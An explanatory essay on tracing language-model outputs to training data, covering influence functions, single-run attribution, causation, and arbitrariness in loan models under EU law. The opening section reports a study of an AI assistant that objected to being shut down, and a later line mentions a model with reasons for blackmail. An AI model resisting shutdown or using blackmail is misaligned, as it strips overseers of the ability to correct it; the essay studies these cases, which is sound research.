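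The researchers scanned at least 10 million passages of training text to find those that made this reply more probable in four language models, which had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. In the smallest model, the top passages had little in common with the reply except some of its words. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another argued that an Israeli government without a majority had no right to "continue existing". In the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

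Other outputs followed the same pattern. When a user asked for false information, the assistant said that Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada and Nickelback was the official government band. In the 810-million-weight model, the top 50 passages for this reply all contained keywords from it, such as "Nickelback". In the 52-billion-weight model, the top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. The researchers also translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that scored highest for the original had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

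Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains how to interpret a list of the training passages that most influenced a reply. If the model spliced its reply together from training text, the top passages should contain statements nearly identical to those in the reply. Passages that share only a theme with the reply suggest that the model has learned something more general.

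No single passage accounted for much of any reply in the largest model. An influence score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage in the training data would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. In that model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight outputs the researchers plotted had a passage above 1. Still, in the 22-billion-weight model, the most influential 1 percent of passages supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

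Grosse and colleagues took these lists as a sign that the assistant's role-play came from imitating similar behaviour in the training text rather than from sophisticated planning. That is plausible, but a list of passages doesn't show how a model computes its reply. The assistant that objected to the shutdown was also larger than any of the four models they analysed and, unlike them, had gone through fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general model into an assistant. The researchers therefore present their results as evidence about why a model could give such a reply before fine-tuning, not about why the finished assistant gave it rather than another.

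The study is out of date as a description of language models, because its largest model was already far smaller than the best models in 2023. Most current work is still based on its method.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s. They start from the assumption that training finds the weights W with the smallest average loss over n examples:

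J(W) = (1/n) Σ_i L(z_i, W)

The loss L(z, W) measures how badly a model with weights W predicts the example z. For text, it is based on the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual words.

Now add a small extra weight ε to one example z. The best weights, W(ε), minimise J(W) + ε L(z, W). At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

∇J(W(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, W(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

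H · dW/dε + ∇L(z, W) = 0

dW/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, W)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Since every example has a weight of 1/n in the average, removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, a step that Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out in their review of the method. The two minus signs cancel. Any quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the log-probability of a reply, then changes by about

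Δf ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, W)

From right to left, ∇L(z, W) measures how the loss on z changes with each weight, H⁻¹ converts that gradient into how the weights would move if z were removed from training, and ∇f converts that movement into a change in the output.

A model with a single weight shows the formula at work. Suppose a shop predicts delivery times by averaging its last ten deliveries, and pays for a faster courier if the prediction is above 4.5 days. The average is 5 days, and one of the ten deliveries took 14. Averaging is the same as minimising the loss L = (W − z)²/2, whose slope is W − z and whose second derivative is 1. The predicted quantity is W itself, so ∇f is also 1. For the slow delivery, the formula gives

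Δf ≈ (1/10) · 1 · 1 · (5 − 14) = −0.9

The estimated prediction without this delivery is 4.1 days. The exact prediction is 4.0, because the other nine deliveries total 36 days. Both are below 4.5, so leaving out this delivery would reverse the decision. The shop pays for the faster courier because of one slow delivery.

The estimate is slightly off because the formula uses the curvature of the full data set, including the tenth that came from the removed example. Dividing −0.9 by the remaining nine tenths gives exactly −1. This error can matter near a threshold. If the removed delivery had taken 9.8 days, the estimate would have been 4.52 and the exact result 4.47, and the formula would have given the wrong answer about whether that delivery changed the decision.

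Large networks violate the formula's assumptions. Many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. H may then have no inverse. It is also far too large to compute, since a full table for 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

Grosse and colleagues replaced H with a related matrix that always has an inverse, and approximated it layer by layer. With this matrix, the formula instead estimates how the weights would move if training continued from where it stopped, with some extra emphasis on z and a penalty for moving far from the current weights and outputs. They checked their estimates against that quantity rather than full retraining, and they expect the method to miss any large reorganisation of a model during training.

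### One run with its randomness fixed

Because of the training randomness R, the same data can produce different models, so earlier methods of data attribution predict how a new model would behave on average. But someone who asks why the assistant objected to a shutdown is asking about that particular model, and even a reliable estimate of the effect of retraining may not describe it.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two questions by splitting the error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

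E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

where f is the true output after training on the changed data and E is the average over the training randomness R. A better method can shrink the first part. The second part comes from R, and no method that looks only at the data can reduce it. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing R. In the equation W = T(D, R), they keep the starting weights and the order of the examples as they were in the original run and change only D.

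Training consists of many small updates, each based on a batch of examples. MAGIC starts from the finished model's output and works back through these updates. At each one, it calculates how slightly changing each example's weight would have altered the final output, and then it adds up the contributions. This gives the exact slope of the output with respect to every example's weight, without inverting H. To predict the effect of a removal, MAGIC assumes that the output continues along this slope.

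The researchers tested these predictions by repeatedly removing a random 1 percent of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, where 1 means the predictions put all the removals in the right order. Existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, the correlation was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. One of these methods was the approximation Grosse and colleagues had used. It was not designed for a single run, but the result is a reason for caution about what its lists of passages imply for any particular model.

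MAGIC becomes less accurate when the researchers remove 20 percent of the data, because the true effect curves away from the straight line, as it did slightly for the delivery times. Tracing each output also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model did, which is practical for a small classifier but hardly for a frontier model. The Gemma test covered only the examples used in fine-tuning, not the much larger body of text from which the model first learned language.

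The output must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights given to training examples, and under many standard training procedures it does not. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves the data from those steps out of the attribution.

MAGIC predicts losses, and so probabilities, but not which word a sampler would have drawn. Suppose it showed that, without one old complaint in its training data, the refund model would have given "approve" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7. If "approve" comes first on the line and the draw was 0.65, the customer received a refund but would have been refused without that complaint. If the draw was 0.30, the customer would have received the refund either way. Tracing a sampled word to a document therefore requires a record of the draw as well as a good attribution method.

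### Whether the methods find the right documents

Attribution methods are hard to compare because nobody knows the correct attribution for most outputs. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this with a benchmark called CATT. They fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on documents containing invented facts. From one set, the model learns that a new function always returns a certain value, and from another it learns rules for sorting objects into queues. Since the facts exist nowhere else, the model can only have learned them from these documents. The researchers then ask the model about each fact in a format the documents don't use, and check whether an attribution method ranks the right documents at the top.

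If N documents state a fact, the score is the share of them that appear among the method's N highest-ranked documents. When the researchers increased N from 1 to 50, the score for the invented functions fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a well-known method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for the approximation from the 2023 study. Documents that copied the question's format but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. For the sorting rules, no method based on the slopes of the loss scored above 0.32. Keyword search did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

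Yu and colleagues trace much of this failure to two features of the calculation. The first is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The second is the usual measure of loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Its slope shrinks as the model becomes more confident. To see this, compare it with the slope of the negative log-odds, −log[p / (1 − p)]:

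∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

At a probability of 0.99, the first slope is a hundredth of the second, so the standard calculation gives very little weight to the tokens the model has learned best. The model may have learned the fact from those tokens.

In one test with distractors and 50 documents for each of 50 facts, a simple method scored 0.01, about what a random ranking would give. Counting only the top ten tokens of each document raised the score to 0.30, using log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across several methods and settings, the two changes improved scores by 35 to 72 percentage points. Log-odds also helped on an existing benchmark that tests methods by retraining. Methods score well on CATT by finding documents that state a fact, but these are not necessarily the documents whose removal would change the answer.

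*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats attribution as a search for causal influence rather than similar wording. Its method takes a sentence that a model has generated and trains two copies of the model a little further on it, one to make the sentence more probable and the other to make it less probable. It then ranks the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

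To check the rankings, the researchers trained a small model on literary texts, removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages for a generated sentence, and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the sentence rose more than when they removed the passages ranked highest by keyword search or two other methods. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only four sentences and a model trained on about two million tokens. A higher loss also shows only that the sentence became less probable, not that the model would have written something else.

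Documents similar to an output are not always the ones that influenced it. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had almost no influence if it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and the reply, even though it contained the same information. A document can also have influence without stating the answer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which influential examples supported a fact only by making certain names or types of relation more likely. The paper distinguishes contributive attribution, which concerns what shaped the model's behaviour, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output.

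Someone checking a medical claim needs a document that supports it, whether or not the model learned from that document. The same document could mislead someone asking why the model made the claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model that lets users retrieve training data similar to an output as part of diagnosing it. Such a search can suggest which data to investigate, but showing that the data contributed to the output would require removing it from training or reliably estimating the effect of doing so.

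### Two documents that state the same fact

A removal test can miss causes here too, as it could with a model that had two sufficient reasons for blackmail. Suppose a different set of ten deliveries also averages 5 days, and two of them took 9 days each. Without one of these, the average is 41/9, or about 4.56, and the shop still pays for the faster courier. Without both, it is 32/8, or 4.0, and the shop doesn't. A test that removes one delivery at a time would miss the effect these two have together.

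Documents that repeat a fact can produce a much stronger version of this. Suppose a model's probability of answering a question correctly depends on two documents as follows:

| Documents in the training data | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.91 |
| Only the first | 0.90 |
| Only the second | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

Removing either document alone lowers the probability by 0.01, while removing both lowers it by 0.89. A method that adds up the effects of single removals would predict a fall of 0.02. MAGIC has the same weakness because it uses a linear approximation. Its tests were unlikely to expose this, because randomly removing 1 percent of the data removes both of two given documents only about once in 10,000 times.

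If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one of them probably changes very little, so each should have a small influence score. Small scores are easily lost among those of irrelevant documents. Part of what the CATT benchmark counts as failure may therefore be an accurate estimate of the effect of removing one document, when the user wanted to know about the whole group.

On the simplest view of causation, an event is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. This view implies that neither document caused the model to learn the fact, which is hard to accept because the model learned it from them. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, the causation of a particular event, that covers such cases.

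To apply Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of a cause, let A and B be 1 if the first and second documents are present, and let K be 1 if the model learns the fact. Ignoring the small differences in probability, K is 1 if A or B is 1. Under the definition, we can test A with B set to 0, and changing A from 1 to 0 then changes K from 1 to 0. The definition also requires that K be 1 whenever A is 1, whether B is 0 or 1 and even if intermediate steps keep their actual values. This is also true, so the first document is a cause of the model learning the fact. By the same reasoning, so is the second.

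In 2015, Halpern revised the definition so that we can hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. B was present, and while it stays present, removing A changes nothing, so A is not a cause by itself. Removing both documents does change K, so the cause is the pair, and each document is part of it. The two definitions classify a single document differently, but both give it a role that the removal test does not detect.

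The order of training can change which document counts as a cause. Suppose the model learned the fact completely from the first document and so learned nothing more from the second. We then need another variable for whether the model learned the fact from the second document, and its actual value is 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove the first document, the model never learns the fact. The first document is therefore a cause by itself and the second is not, even though the model would have learned the fact from the second if the first had been missing. The order of the documents is part of the training randomness, so the same two documents could swap roles in another run.

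In real training, though, both documents usually change the weights to some extent. The Shapley value from game theory can divide the credit between them by averaging each document's effect over all the orders in which the documents could be added. Here, each document adds 0.88 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, so each receives 0.445, and the two shares add up to the full 0.89. An exact calculation is impractical for a large data set because it would require training a model on every possible subset.

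In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested redundancy by retraining small language models with 14 to 160 million weights. They studied induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mia Sara" has appeared, for example, an induction head makes "Sara" more likely after the next "Mia". They identified up to 10 percent of the training samples as the most influential for these heads, often highly repetitive text such as computer markup. Removing these samples made the heads form later and duplicating them made the heads form earlier, while removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect.

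But the heads eventually became about equally strong whether the researchers removed or duplicated the influential samples. Even when they prevented the model from learning from a random 95 percent of the samples, the heads still developed to some extent. Chen and colleagues call the heads' formation a collective property of the data. The model would have developed such heads anyway from the repetition in the rest of the text, so the influential samples explain only why a head appeared by a certain step rather than later.

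The objection to a shutdown probably has the same structure, though nobody has tested this by retraining. The scene with Hal had the highest score in the largest model, but its own effect was small, and the training text contained many other passages about characters who want to go on living. Naming Hal is therefore too specific, like saying the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet. A better explanation is that the model learned from many stories of this kind, which one could test by retraining it without the whole group.

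### The argument that the weights are enough

The training data may help explain an output even though they affect it only through the weights.

A factor can cause an outcome even if a later factor screens it off. Suppose a spark starts a fire, and the fire produces smoke. Once we know there is a fire, knowing about the spark doesn't change the probability of smoke, but the spark still caused the smoke. Air pressure similarly screens off a barometer reading from a storm, but the reading doesn't cause the storm. Screening off therefore cannot distinguish a distant cause from something that is not a cause. An intervention can, because preventing the spark prevents the smoke, while moving the barometer's needle doesn't affect the storm.

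To test whether training data explain an output, researchers can change the data and train the model again. When Berdoz and colleagues did this, the generated sentences became less probable. Ilyas and Engstrom changed the data while keeping the training randomness fixed, and the losses changed almost exactly as they had predicted. The data therefore help explain the output. Holding the weights fixed hides this effect because the data affect the output only through the weights.

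The argument would also exclude too much. If an explanation left out every screened-off cause, it would leave out the weights, the prompt and the machine's computation as well as the training data, and only p and the random draw would remain.

In a more careful version of the argument, the training data are a cause of the output, but citing them doesn't improve the explanation because the link from the weights to the output is more stable. On this view, including the history of the weights is like naming the person who struck the match when explaining why smoke rises from a fire.

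Whether this is right depends on which decisions we compare. The training data cannot explain why the refund model approves a claim for a cracked lamp but refuses one for a scratched lamp, since the data are the same in both cases. But they may help explain why this model approves the cracked lamp when another supplier's model refuses it. Both models receive the same letter, so the decisions differ because the weights differ, and the weights may differ because of the training data. Grosse and colleagues had this kind of question in mind when they limited their results to the model's initial repertoire.

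Training data can also be useful in practice because people can read the documents and form an idea of what a model might have learned from them, whereas nobody can read billions of weights. An engineer who knows that the training text is full of generous shopkeepers may predict the model's verdicts better than one who has only the weights. In that case, the data serve as evidence about the weights. If researchers could describe in plain terms what the weights do, they would no longer need the data for this purpose, but the data would still help explain why two models differ.

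The two kinds of explanation need separate evidence. Matlin and colleagues point out that identifying which data contributed doesn't establish how those data shaped the model's computation. Conversely, the features that researchers found behind a planned rhyme don't show which poems the model learned them from.

### Selecting a model or changing one

Another argument against the data as the explanation of an individual decision comes from the philosophy of biology. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober argued that natural selection explains the make-up of a population but not why an individual has the traits it has. He compared selection to a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any particular child can, since that child would have been able to read without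 being admitted. The explanation for that lies in how the child learned.

People often compare training to evolution, because both produce complicated abilities that nobody designed in detail. If the comparison extended to what each can explain, training would explain why the models in use approve claims for cracked lamps, but not why this particular model does. The training data would then be irrelevant to explaining the individual decision.

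The comparison breaks down at exactly this point. In its simplest form, gradient descent, the procedure that trains language models, repeats one step:

W_new = W_old − η ∇L(z, W_old)

where z is the current example and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step changes the weights of one system so that it predicts z slightly better. There is no population of rival models from which the procedure keeps some and discards others. Gradient descent is more like the lessons that taught the child to read than the rule that let the child into the room. Sober's distinction therefore supports the data as an explanation of an individual model's traits.

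Gradient descent does not select from a population in Sober's sense when it picks one setting of the weights from a vast number of possible settings. The children in his example existed and could read before anyone applied the rule, but the other settings of the weights never existed as models. One might also doubt that the untrained network, which produces gibberish, is the same individual as the finished model. MAGIC's question still has a definite answer, because MAGIC holds the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed.

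Sober's claim is controversial. The philosopher Karen Neander argued that selection over many generations can help explain an individual's traits. When selection makes some variants common, it changes which further variants are likely to arise. A complex organ such as an eye may depend on many such stages. If she is right, selection and modification differ less in what they can explain than Sober thought.

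Gradient descent also builds on its earlier results, but within a single system. Matlin and colleagues note that some data become useful only after a model has learned the prerequisites, and that data which helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. A document's effect therefore depends on when in training the model encounters it.

Genuine selection does occur elsewhere in model development. Suppose the refund system's supplier trains ten models on different data and releases the one that approves the most claims. The choice explains why the shop has a lenient model rather than a strict one, but not why that model is lenient, since it was already lenient when the supplier chose it. Selection can also happen during training, as when a model produces several answers and a program rewards the best, but each reward changes the model.

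## One loan applicant and two training runs

The order of a model's training documents can change which of them it learns a fact from, and it can also change the model's decisions. Suppose a bank trains a small neural network on its records of past borrowers to predict who will repay, then trains it again on the same records with a different random seed. Each model predicts correctly for 82 percent of new borrowers, but one accepts a particular applicant and the other rejects her. Neither model makes its decisions with any random sampling, so each would give her the same answer every time she applied.

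### How the same records produce two models

In the equation W = T(D, R), the two runs share the data D and differ in the training randomness R. A neural network usually has many settings of the weights that fit the records about equally well, and the random starting weights affect which of them training reaches. The order of the records matters because each training step depends on the weights the previous step produced. Some simpler models, such as logistic regression, avoid both effects. Logistic regression normally has a single best setting of the weights, and training reaches it from any starting point if it runs for long enough.

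Many studies of disagreement between models also use resampling. Researchers draw records at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the same size. Some borrowers then appear several times, and on average about 37 percent don't appear at all. This imitates having collected records from other borrowers in the same population. Resampling changes D, so a different verdict afterward doesn't show that R was responsible.

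### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example of equally accurate models that disagree. It has 100 people in four equal groups, defined by two yes-or-no features. People with exactly one of the features have a good outcome, and the others have a bad one. A linear classifier gives points for each feature and compares the total with a cut-off, so it can get at most three of the four groups right. Four different classifiers get three groups right, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same prediction from all four.

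Marx and colleagues define predictive multiplicity as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models that give conflicting predictions. The competing models are those whose error rate is close to that of the best one:

S_ε = { h : error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε }

Here h₀ is the best model and ε is the tolerance. Ambiguity is the share of people whose verdict would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that would change if the developer replaced h₀ with a single competitor.

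Accuracy limits the discrepancy. When there are only two possible verdicts, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the disagreements can't outnumber the errors of both models together:

discrepancy ≤ 2 · error(h₀) + ε

In the example with four groups, each model is wrong about 25 percent of people, and the discrepancy reaches the limit of 50 percent.

The researchers then used data on criminal defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had scored for risk of reoffending. The best linear model for predicting rearrest was wrong in about a third of cases. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the discrepancy was 17 percent and the ambiguity 44 percent. Across eight criminal justice datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent.

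These figures cover every linear model within the tolerance, including many that an ordinary training run might never produce. When the researchers instead compared 1,100 models produced by varying the settings of a standard procedure, the ambiguity for the COMPAS data was only 10 percent. The 44 percent figure therefore measures how many verdicts could differ, and we can infer little from it about how often retraining would change one.

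### How often two runs agree

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a given person. They call it self-consistency and estimate it from B models, of which B₁ accept the person and B₀ reject her:

SC = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

Suppose the bank trains 100 models and 60 accept the applicant. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of different models. The two models disagree in 2 × 40 × 60 = 4,800 of these pairs, so the self-consistency is 1 − 4,800/9,900 = 0.515. If every future run has a 60 percent chance of accepting her, two new runs agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The minimum for many runs is 0.5, so a 60–40 split is almost as inconsistent as possible. A self-consistency of 0.7 corresponds to a split of about 82 to 18.

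Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on resampled records from the COMPAS data. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency, the probability that two of these models agree about a person, below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, it was effectively 0.5. Disagreement was much rarer in an old set of census records that researchers use to predict income, where most people scored above 0.9.

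In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) tested the starting weights separately, which makes their study closer to the bank's case. For each dataset in the table below, they trained 500 neural networks on the same records with different starting weights. In a separate test, they trained 500 that differed by the removal of a single training record. They then drew 24 models at a time and counted the test cases on which the 24 did not all agree.

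| Dataset | Different starting weights | One record removed |
|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 57.0% | 26.2% |
| Warfarin doses | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| Income from census records | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Taiwanese credit default | 8.2% | 3.1% |

The study covered seven datasets, including two image datasets on which fewer networks were trained. In six of the seven, the starting weights mattered more than the removal of one record. The German figure is so high partly because the models were trained on only 800 records. The measure is also very sensitive, since an applicant counts if even one model gives a different decision. If 97 percent of models would accept an applicant, there is still about an even chance that at least one of 24 would reject them.

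Models that agree on a decision can base it on different features. Black and colleagues calculated which five features of each German application most affected a model's output. On average, two models with different starting weights shared fewer than two of the five. For the Taiwanese data, they shared almost four.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, found that varying only the training settings can hide disagreement. They invented a dataset in which half of the cases were pure guesswork, because indistinguishable people were equally likely to have good or bad outcomes. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 cases with varied seeds and settings, and the trees mostly agreed even about the guesswork. When each tree had its own fresh sample, the trees split almost evenly on those cases,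 as they should. The trees that shared a sample had presumably all learned its accidental patterns. On real employment data, conflicts were also fewest when the training sample stayed fixed. However, the study allowed the models it compared to differ in accuracy by up to ten percentage points, so some were clearly worse than others.

For these trees, the choice of sample mattered more than the seed. This is compatible with the results for neural networks, since drawing a fresh sample changes far more of the training data than removing one record does.

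### A record that widens the spread

If every training run can produce a different model, then changing the data changes a whole distribution of models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, ask how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. If X is an output of a model trained on all the data and Y the same output after the removal of one record, they compare X and Y in three ways:

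mean influence = E(X) − E(Y)

variance influence = Var(Y) − Var(X)

Wasserstein influence = W₂(X, Y)

The Wasserstein distance W₂ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it captures changes in both the average and the spread.

A model with two weights shows why the average is not enough. Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and accepts anyone above 0.5, where x₁ is 1 for people with a regular income and x₂ is 1 for people with a guarantor. The applicant has a regular income but no guarantor, so her score is w₁. Training on the ordinary records brings w₁ to 0.6 in every run. None of these records includes a guarantor, so w₂ stays at its random starting value, which is 0.4 in half of the runs and −0.4 in the rest.

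The bank then adds one last record, of a borrower who had both features and repaid 60 percent of the loan. It trains the model on this record with one step of gradient descent, using the loss (score − 0.6)²/2 and a step size of 0.5. If w₂ started at 0.4, the model gives this borrower a score of 1.0, which is 0.4 too high, and the step lowers both weights by 0.2. If w₂ started at −0.4, the score is 0.4 too low, and the step raises both weights by 0.2.

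| Starting value of w₂ | Applicant's score without the record | Applicant's score with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 (accept) | 0.4 (reject) |
| −0.4 | 0.6 (accept) | 0.8 (accept) |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The record's mean influence on the applicant's score is zero. A method that averages over runs would therefore show no effect on her, although the record cut her chance of a loan from 100 to 50 percent. The Wasserstein influence is 0.2, because every run's score moves by that amount.

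Real records can have effects like this. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. (This point had the opposite effect to the bank's record, since including it made the runs more alike.) They also found images of handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance a lot and the average little, and confirmed this by retraining.

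To find such records without retraining the model for each one, they train it several times on the full data. Within each run, they estimate the effect of removing a given record, much as MAGIC does for a single run. They then compare the distributions with and without the record.

### Influence that depends on the order

If the borrower with a guarantor had come first instead of last, the ordinary records would then have brought w₁ back to 0.6, and the applicant's score would have been the same as without that borrower. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect of order in a real network. The researchers trained the network on handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of two images from the same class. One of these images had a high influence score when the network saw it early and a much lower one when it came later. When the data were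 shuffled repeatedly, influence functions and two other standard methods, TRAK and TracIn, often picked different images as the most influential.

Panda and colleagues treat this dependence on order as a defect, because they want to know which data to delete before retraining, and the next run will have a new order. They propose measuring a record's influence by how easily one could tell from the results of training whether the record was in the data. But a score that changes with the order may be correct for explaining a decision by an existing model. The order is part of that model's history, and in the bank's case it determines whether the extra record affects the applicant.

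Averages also hide a choice about what counts as influence. In an example from the same paper, removing one data point always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by a full percentage point, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but someone who will retrain once should remove the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

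### What explains the rejection

The training data can't explain why one model rejected the applicant and the other accepted her, because both models learned from the same records. They reach opposite decisions on the same application because their weights differ, and the weights differ because of the starting values and the order of the records that each run happened to use. Chance during training is therefore part of why the bank's model treats her as it does.

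The data still explain why 60 runs in 100 accept her, when other records might have led 95 to do so. They can also help cause her rejection. In the example with two weights, removing the extra record would have got her the loan in every run that rejects her. That record was present in both runs, so it doesn't explain why they differ, but it is a cause of the rejection in the run that rejected her.

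Chance during training also affects applicants differently from a random draw at output. The bank makes the training draw once, and its effect stays in the weights. Everyone who later submits the same details gets the same verdict until the bank trains a new model.

### Whether the arbitrariness matters

The bank can't defend the rejection by pointing to the model's accuracy, because the model that would have accepted the applicant is just as accurate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises the usual complaint that decisions are hard to justify on substantive grounds when they depend on a choice between equally defensible models, and that individuals suffer the consequences. Marx and colleagues conclude that the people affected should have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest its predictions. Some groups can also be affected more than others. In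 Marx and colleagues' data on violent reoffending, competing models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 percent of African-American defendants and 37.2 percent of white defendants.

In the bank's defense, no model predicts repayment perfectly, so some people will suffer from errors whichever model it picks. Frohnapfel and colleagues, who criticize the practice, accept that multiplicity is not a failure by the developer. The bank also treats everyone with the same details alike. Disagreement between models can even protect applicants. *Data as a Lever* (2025) notes that more multiplicity may be preferable in lending and hiring because it prevents a monoculture, in which every firm makes the same decisions. If five banks train their own models and each has an independent 60 percent chance of accepting the applicant, all five reject her about 1 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent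 if they all buy the same model.

The appeal to equal treatment is weak, because a bank that rejected everyone whose surname began with M would also treat like cases alike. The point about unavoidable errors is stronger, but it assumes that the bank must let the model decide. Cooper and colleagues let an ensemble of models abstain when its members disagreed too much. On the old census data, the error rate was close to 40 percent among the cases the ensemble set aside, compared with 17 percent for ordinary forests on all cases. A bank that sent such applicants to a loan officer would lose very little useful prediction.

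This remedy leaves few cases undecided in some datasets and many in others. When Black and colleagues had ensembles of 20 networks vote and abstain without a clear majority, the ensembles set aside 2.3 percent of the Taiwanese credit cases and 16.5 percent of the German ones. For the COMPAS data, the rule that Cooper and colleagues used with random forests would set aside almost half. Even when the models agree, they can all be wrong. The arbitrariness seems hardest to excuse where a bank could easily have identified the disputed cases and the applicant has nowhere else to apply.

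Frohnapfel and colleagues want developers to give banks a way to see, for each applicant, what share of comparable models disagree with the majority. For this applicant, that share is 40 percent. They base the proposal on the European Union's AI Act, which requires the documentation of high-risk systems to cover accuracy for "specific persons". They acknowledge that the proposal goes beyond what the Act currently requires of firms that use such systems. The duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July 2026 National Law Review report.

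### The explanation an applicant can demand

European data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (case C-203/22), concerned CK, a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

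A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the firm had to give CK. The expert's list included the personal data the firm had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the regulation.

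According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't set a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

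A bank that gave the applicant a complete list of its model's weights would therefore not have met this duty, even though the weights determine her result. Telling her that it would have accepted her with 200 euros more monthly income might help to meet it. That statement describes a change to her application with the weights held fixed, and leaves out the training data and the training randomness. It also holds only for the model the bank used. Marx and colleagues warn that competing models can lead to contradictory explanations of a loan refusal, so under the other model she might have needed a longer credit history instead.

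The Court requires an account of the procedure actually applied, so the bank could probably comply without mentioning that 60 of 100 training runs would have accepted her. The dispute in Vienna was not about retrained models. But the Court held that an explanation is meant to let a person understand and challenge the decision, and an applicant who knew about the 60 runs would have a much better basis for challenging it.

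## A Go move found by search

The loan model computes its decision in a single pass. Other systems compare their options at the moment of decision, so the result depends more on the machine's own process. The best-known example is a move that AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, played in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

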